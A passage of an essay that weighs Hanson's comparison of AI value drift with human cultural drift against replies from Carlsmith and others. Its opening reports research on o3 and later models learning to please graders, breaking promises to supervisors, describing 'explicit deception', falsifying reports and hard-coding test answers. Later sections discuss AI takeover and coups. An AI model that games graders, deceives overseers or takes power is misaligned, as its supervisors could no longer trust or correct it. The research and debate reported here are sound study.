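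They then trained copies of each stage further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to change what the copies believed about the grader. For example, one copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while another learned the reverse. If the two copies wrote different code, the difference showed whose preference carried more weight. On average across fourteen coding tests, later stages of o3 followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less in tests that didn't involve the grader, such as those where users and leadership had opposing preferences.

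The team also tried this with honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed in order to finish the job. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

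This is good evidence that a model can inherit a human concept without a firm attachment to it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late model describes its plan as "explicit deception" and then carries it out, though it evidently knows what a promise is. But plenty of schoolchildren also want a good mark and learn to please the examiner, so the result makes o3's motives look more human than alien.

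It also complicates Hanson's comparison with upbringing. This run rewarded results and was hardly an attempt to teach honesty, so it can't show that such an attempt would fail. It does show that companies won't get human-like products just by wanting them, because a model learns from what the grader scores. The researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested, mostly coding tasks, and the stages they studied were not finished products.

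Newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent".

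Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the same paper. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They trained the copies on workplace documents and decisions, then tested their coding style. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. Results on three other kinds of task were mostly similar, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on all three. The researchers think this is partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

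So deliberate training can give a model a loyalty that carries over to quite different work, though the training may have to overcome an existing leaning. The experiment can't show whether the loyalty would survive long training for capability. Loyalty to a party is also much narrower than a set of human values. A model that faithfully serves its users takes on whatever aims they have.

Carlsmith finds the wider record more reassuring. He thinks fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He says that AIs that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons humans can recognise, such as finishing a task, and that he has yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly strange goal. He complains that pessimists learn only from the bad incidents. He still thinks it quite plausible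 that current AIs' motives would look very alien if we understood them. He was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking for himself.

The o3 results make good behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that seeks approval will also behave well whenever it treats a situation as a test. Even a perfect test of today's models would cover only half of Hanson's comparison, because nobody can run the same test on humans after 1,500 years of cultural change. The best substitute is the record of past cultures, whose members all had human brains. That record gives some reason to expect future humans to stay closer to our values than a badly trained AI would, but much less reason to expect them to stay closer than an AI whose makers had managed to teach it human values.

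## When a change of values becomes unacceptable

Even if Hanson is right that human values, left to themselves, would drift as far from today's as AI values would, people might still have good reason to fear AI more than their own descendants. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people, overthrow governments and take property from the fear that they will make a future with almost nothing of value in it. The argument from value drift mainly addresses the second fear. Someone could accept all of it and still expect to be safer among human descendants than among AIs, even if the values of both were strange to them.

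### Killing and dispossession

How strange someone's values are doesn't determine whether they will harm others. Monks want very little of what their neighbours want and seldom harm them, whereas a burglar and his victim want the same jewellery. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from other people in being willing to murder. Parents who keep their babies away from Bob are responding to a real danger, so Hanson's charge of "othering" would be misplaced.

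Hanson writes in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have eventually won most conflicts with their living ancestors, and he expects AIs to do the same. But the conflicts that young people usually win are about things like religion, marriage and who runs the family firm, and the older people who lose them mostly keep their houses. There are terrible exceptions, such as the students who beat teachers to death in China's Cultural Revolution, but no generation has wiped out the one before it.

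Affection and self-interest each explain part of this. The young know that they will be old one day, which gives them a reason to keep up the customs that protect the old. An AI lacks that reason because it will never become an elderly human. Aaronson suggests a grimmer comparison in the comments under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, pointing out that humans have displaced less intelligent species and that technologically advanced civilisations have wiped out less advanced ones.

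Hanson responds by questioning how safe people are from their human descendants. Anyone who thinks AIs are far more dangerous must believe that human descendants would rarely kill their elders even if culture changed much faster than it does now, and he asks how sure they are of that. Nobody can be very sure, but Hanson himself relies on past trends to predict that values will keep changing, and over the same period people have rarely killed their elders.

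### Protection by law, property and competition

Hanson thinks people worry too much about values and not enough about law. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, he tells Aaronson that someone moving to a foreign country would ask whether it had a stable legal system and respected property, not whether its people shared their values. In his view, competition and law also keep large corporations in line.

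Aaronson replied with the example of a Jewish person deciding whether to move back to Europe in the 1930s. The laws might have looked acceptable, but the culture would have been a better guide to future laws. He also doubted the comparison with corporations, because they consist of people whom others can blame. Hanson answered that people in corporations behave because the law can hold them accountable, and that it could hold AIs accountable too. He said there were many known ways to do this, though society had not yet chosen one.

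AIs might have reasons to respect human property. Assadi notes in *The case for AI property rights* that Alaska holds about $1 trillion of wealth, and that the other 49 states could change the law and seize it. He thinks everyone's fear of being next generally prevents such seizures. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would wonder whether it was the next target, and people and machines would stop working and investing. The argument depends on AIs seeing the robbery as a precedent. American settlers took Native land while respecting one another's deeds, because everyone knew which group they belonged to. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly.

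Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic about current law. They argue that it will probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations can.

An example with invented numbers shows how this might help. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open war is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore attack and end up with 1. If contracts let the two sides trade, and trade raises the value of peace to 5, attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice, because it is still worth only 4. Each side still has to trust the other to stay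 peaceful.

If AIs become much stronger than humans, they may gain little from trading with humans and lose almost nothing by attacking them. Carlsmith similarly objects that Hanson takes too much for granted, because the legal and social incentives that now protect people from murder and violent overthrow may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

Hanson concedes some of this. In 2023 he wrote that displaced older minds could hope to retire to the margins and live off their investments, but that nobody should count on it if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. He also accepted that a single runaway AI would be less likely than a world of AIs to respect the property of obsolete humans. He has pointed out to readers who expect extermination that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. One reader replied that foragers survived mostly in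 places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want.

Even if everyone respected property rights, people who own nothing could starve. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson predicts that once AIs can do almost all human work, wages will fall to what an AI needs to subsist, which is well below what a human needs. He advises people to insure against this, and those who own insurance or shares could then live comfortably.

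Hanson's case for competition is stronger if, as he expects, AIs don't act as one bloc. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett concludes from this that copies of one model might not behave like a single agent. He adds that an AI planning a coup would have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose it, and that an AI trained to catch deception would have no strong reason to switch sides just because the deceiver was also an AI.

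Another commenter, Nick K., replied that this assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. If they aren't, he thought, the result for humans could be the same even if the AIs failed to unite. European empires often fought each other and still took other people's land. Barnett's argument is a reason to think a secret, coordinated takeover is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think humans would be safe from rival AIs that each see humans as an obstacle.

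### The speed of change

Aaronson thinks the rate of change matters most. According to Lantz, Aaronson says people would accept each generation changing by 1%, even if this eventually led to a very different future. He finds an abrupt takeover much more worrying, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. At 1% a generation, about 37% of the original values would remain after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years, but each generation would have a lifetime to teach the next one and argue with it.

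Hanson expects each version of AI to differ only a little from the one before. If so, Aaronson's worry applies mainly to foom, a scenario in which a single AI improves itself very fast and overtakes everyone else. But many small steps can come quickly, and Hanson doesn't think calendar time should matter much. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says people should accept about as much change in digital minds as biological humans would have gone through without them, even if that change happens sooner.

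This is reasonable from the digital minds' point of view. An em that thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and it would be odd to expect it not to change. But the people around it would have had only one year to influence it.

Hanson told Mowshowitz that he doesn't expect change to happen faster than we can adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were. If those are AIs, the economy could adapt very well while most living people could not. The speed of change matters a great deal to the people alive at the time, even if it may have little effect on where values end up.

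### What the ancient Greeks would think of us

Most people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of everyone who came after them. This seems to be a reason to leave our descendants' values alone, and Hanson often reasons this way about ancestors. Carlsmith thinks it is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If people carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be grateful that nobody had interfered.

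He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad after learning the facts and thinking it through, a test known as endorsement on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that no person is by nature another's property. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Mowshowitz is optimistic about this test. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says most people from the past would come to endorse most of our values on reflection, including our rejection of slavery. He thinks someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop minding the end of that worship once the benefits were gone. Aaronson similarly suggests Plato might find our world ordinary after living in it for ten years. But people can get used to something without endorsing it, as prisoners do with their cells. Ten years among people who all think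 alike can also change someone's mind without giving them a good argument.

The test is awkward for Hanson because he says reason has had little to do with changes in values. If values changed mostly because of wealth, competition and chance, we have no particular reason to expect the Greeks to approve of the outcome. Carlsmith says Hanson seems to want to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should copy their lack of control over the future, which sounds like a way to get a future that would horrify us too.

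Hanson could partly answer this by saying that people may still endorse a change on reflection when its cause was economic. They would endorse the end of slavery, for example, even if economic change had done more than moral argument to bring it about. Carlsmith himself suspects that Hanson overestimates how upset the Greeks would be. But if the Greeks would approve, past value change looks much more like progress, and Hanson can't use it to show that people should accept changes they would reject on reflection.

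### Turning the argument round

Hanson uses the similarity between drift in human values and drift in AI values to reassure people about AI, but it could just as well alarm them about humans. Carlsmith imagines that, even without AI, future humans would come to have values as empty to us as those of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In that case, someone who cares whether the future is good should want more control over human values too. The similarity alone doesn't show which conclusion is right. Which one people draw depends on whether they start out believing that human drift is acceptable or that alignment failure is a disaster.

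Hanson's best reply is that controlling values would be worse than letting them drift. In his conversations with Grace and Mowshowitz, as Lantz reports them, he says that delaying AI to gain more control over values would probably make no difference in the long run, and that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished. Stopping drift would also take a world government, which he considers very dangerous. He fears that such a government would keep humanity in the solar system, where it would slowly decay. Mowshowitz agrees about much of the danger but says he would accept it to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good.

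These are good reasons not to try to freeze values, but people have less drastic options. An article in Forethought's newsletter proposes building AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. It says this would be much better than locking in today's values, keeping humans in control, or leaving the future to whatever mixture of humans and AIs emerges. The AIs would have to respond to good arguments and not merely to persuasive ones, which is hard even for people.

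Those who want more control also have to decide how closely future values must match their own. In the next essay in his series, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, and that a future missing just one part of it could be worthless. For example, beings who never felt bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with that future. If small differences in values ruin everything when someone very powerful pursues those values to the limit, then most humans may be as bad as paperclip-makers by one another's standards. Even falling in love or reading a book might change a person's values enough to make their later self unacceptable to their earlier one.

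Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips. He is also wary of judging anyone by what they would do with total power over the universe. Most people would fail that test, which is a good argument for not giving anyone such power. That argument supports Hanson's preference for a world of many competing agents, but only if those agents are decent enough to leave each other alone.

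### Creating Sally or Bill

Carlsmith answers Hanson's charge of brainwashing with a story about a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who only wants paperclips. You push the boulder towards a different button, which creates Bill, who believes in following moral rules. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

The story works well for a choice between designs that nobody has built yet. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that current AI training looks quite different and raises much more serious concerns about brainwashing. Developers keep altering an existing system until it behaves as they want. Whether this wrongs the system depends on whether it has interests that the alterations override, which nobody knows yet. The risk presumably grows as systems become more like someone with settled wishes. An em would have such wishes from the start, so rewriting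 it to no longer mind unpaid work would be very close to brainwashing a person.

Choosing the character of one new mind is also a smaller step than fixing the character of all its successors. Parents, for example, teach a child honesty but leave the grandchildren's upbringing to the child. Hanson asked Grace to imagine that people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. She said they did build the computers they wanted at the time. He agreed, but said they hadn't tried to constrain all the later ones. They disagreed less than it seemed, since nothing in Hanson's example counts against being careful about the first machines.

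### What Hanson would count as a bad outcome

Mowshowitz tried to find out how bad AIs would have to be before Hanson regretted them. He imagined a grandchild who squanders the family fortune. A grandparent might merely be sad, or might wish the grandchild had never been born and want to burn the inheritance. In Lantz's account, Hanson answered that he would regret AI if he would have preferred humanity to live some number of years longer and then go extinct. When asked for a plausible example, Hanson said he found such judgments very hard to make.

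Hanson did name one outcome that would disappoint him, a future with no complexity, only "vast uniformity going to the horizon". The universe already looks like that to him, and he hopes for something better. He doesn't expect AI to produce such uniformity, because larger economies tend to support more variety. Complexity alone is a weak requirement, though. Carlsmith wonders whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips alone. A commenter on the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says that Hanson explicitly doesn't want the future to go well by anything like present human values. That is a little unfair, since Hanson expects love, laughter and law to last in some form. But he expects them to last because they are useful, and says much less about whether he would mind losing them if they stopped being useful.

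More recently he has found a kind of value change that does frighten him. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that culture has stopped evolving properly. Cultural evolution works when there are many different cultures and the bad ones fail faster than new mistakes build up. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often died out in wars, famines and plagues. Today the world has one dominant elite culture, its heroes are activists who push for big cultural changes, and hardly any culture dies. Firms and technologies still improve because people can vary them one at a time, but shared norms are drifting into maladaptive forms, which make the people who hold them less likely to last.

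His main evidence is falling fertility. If fertility keeps falling, he expects the population to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop, until small religious groups such as the Amish take over. They have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, they would grow nearly 33,000-fold in three centuries.

He thinks AI could solve the problem. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures more than they let it shape their own. Laws that tied AIs to human culture to keep them aligned, or that protected them from market pressure, would prevent this. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects digital minds to earn so little that they could fall victim to "poverty, disease, and war" as easily as people did centuries ago, which is partly why he thinks selection would work on them.

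Hanson now accepts a version of the reversed argument, since he thinks human drift is bad enough to need a remedy. But he judges a culture by whether it is adaptive, while Carlsmith asks whether the people who came before it would endorse it on reflection.

### Whether adaptiveness is enough

Hanson defends this standard by arguing that maladaptive lineages disappear, and your distant descendants can't do what you want if they don't exist. This is a good argument that adaptiveness is necessary, at least for anyone whose hopes depend on a lineage lasting a very long time. But it doesn't show that adaptiveness is enough, because a family could survive by abandoning everything its founders cared about.

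*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since Hanson wants people to look at their culture from outside and yet be alarmed on behalf of humanity. A commenter under *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that Hanson conflates the spread of a culture, the number of children its members have, and the profit an AI earns for its owner. These can conflict. Modern culture has spread worldwide while its members have had fewer children, and a very profitable AI might neither help a culture spread nor lead its members to have more children.

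The conflict gets worse if culture no longer depends on people. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) compares ideas to diseases. A virus that kills its main host too quickly stops spreading, which limits how deadly it can become. Ideas have faced a similar limit. In the 1850s a prophecy led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle, and the famine that followed helped end the belief. A virus that spreads mainly in one species has no such limit on the harm it does to another. If ideas come to spread mainly among AIs, selection will no longer weed out the ones that are deadly to humans.

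An AI culture could therefore be very well adapted and still kill everyone. Hanson thinks this is unlikely because of his forecasts about law, trade and what AIs will inherit. But if such a culture arose, we couldn't object to it on the grounds of adaptiveness. Nor could we object on those grounds to his uniform future, if the uniform things were good at making more of themselves. That prospect disappoints him, which suggests that he, too, wants more from his descendants than survival.
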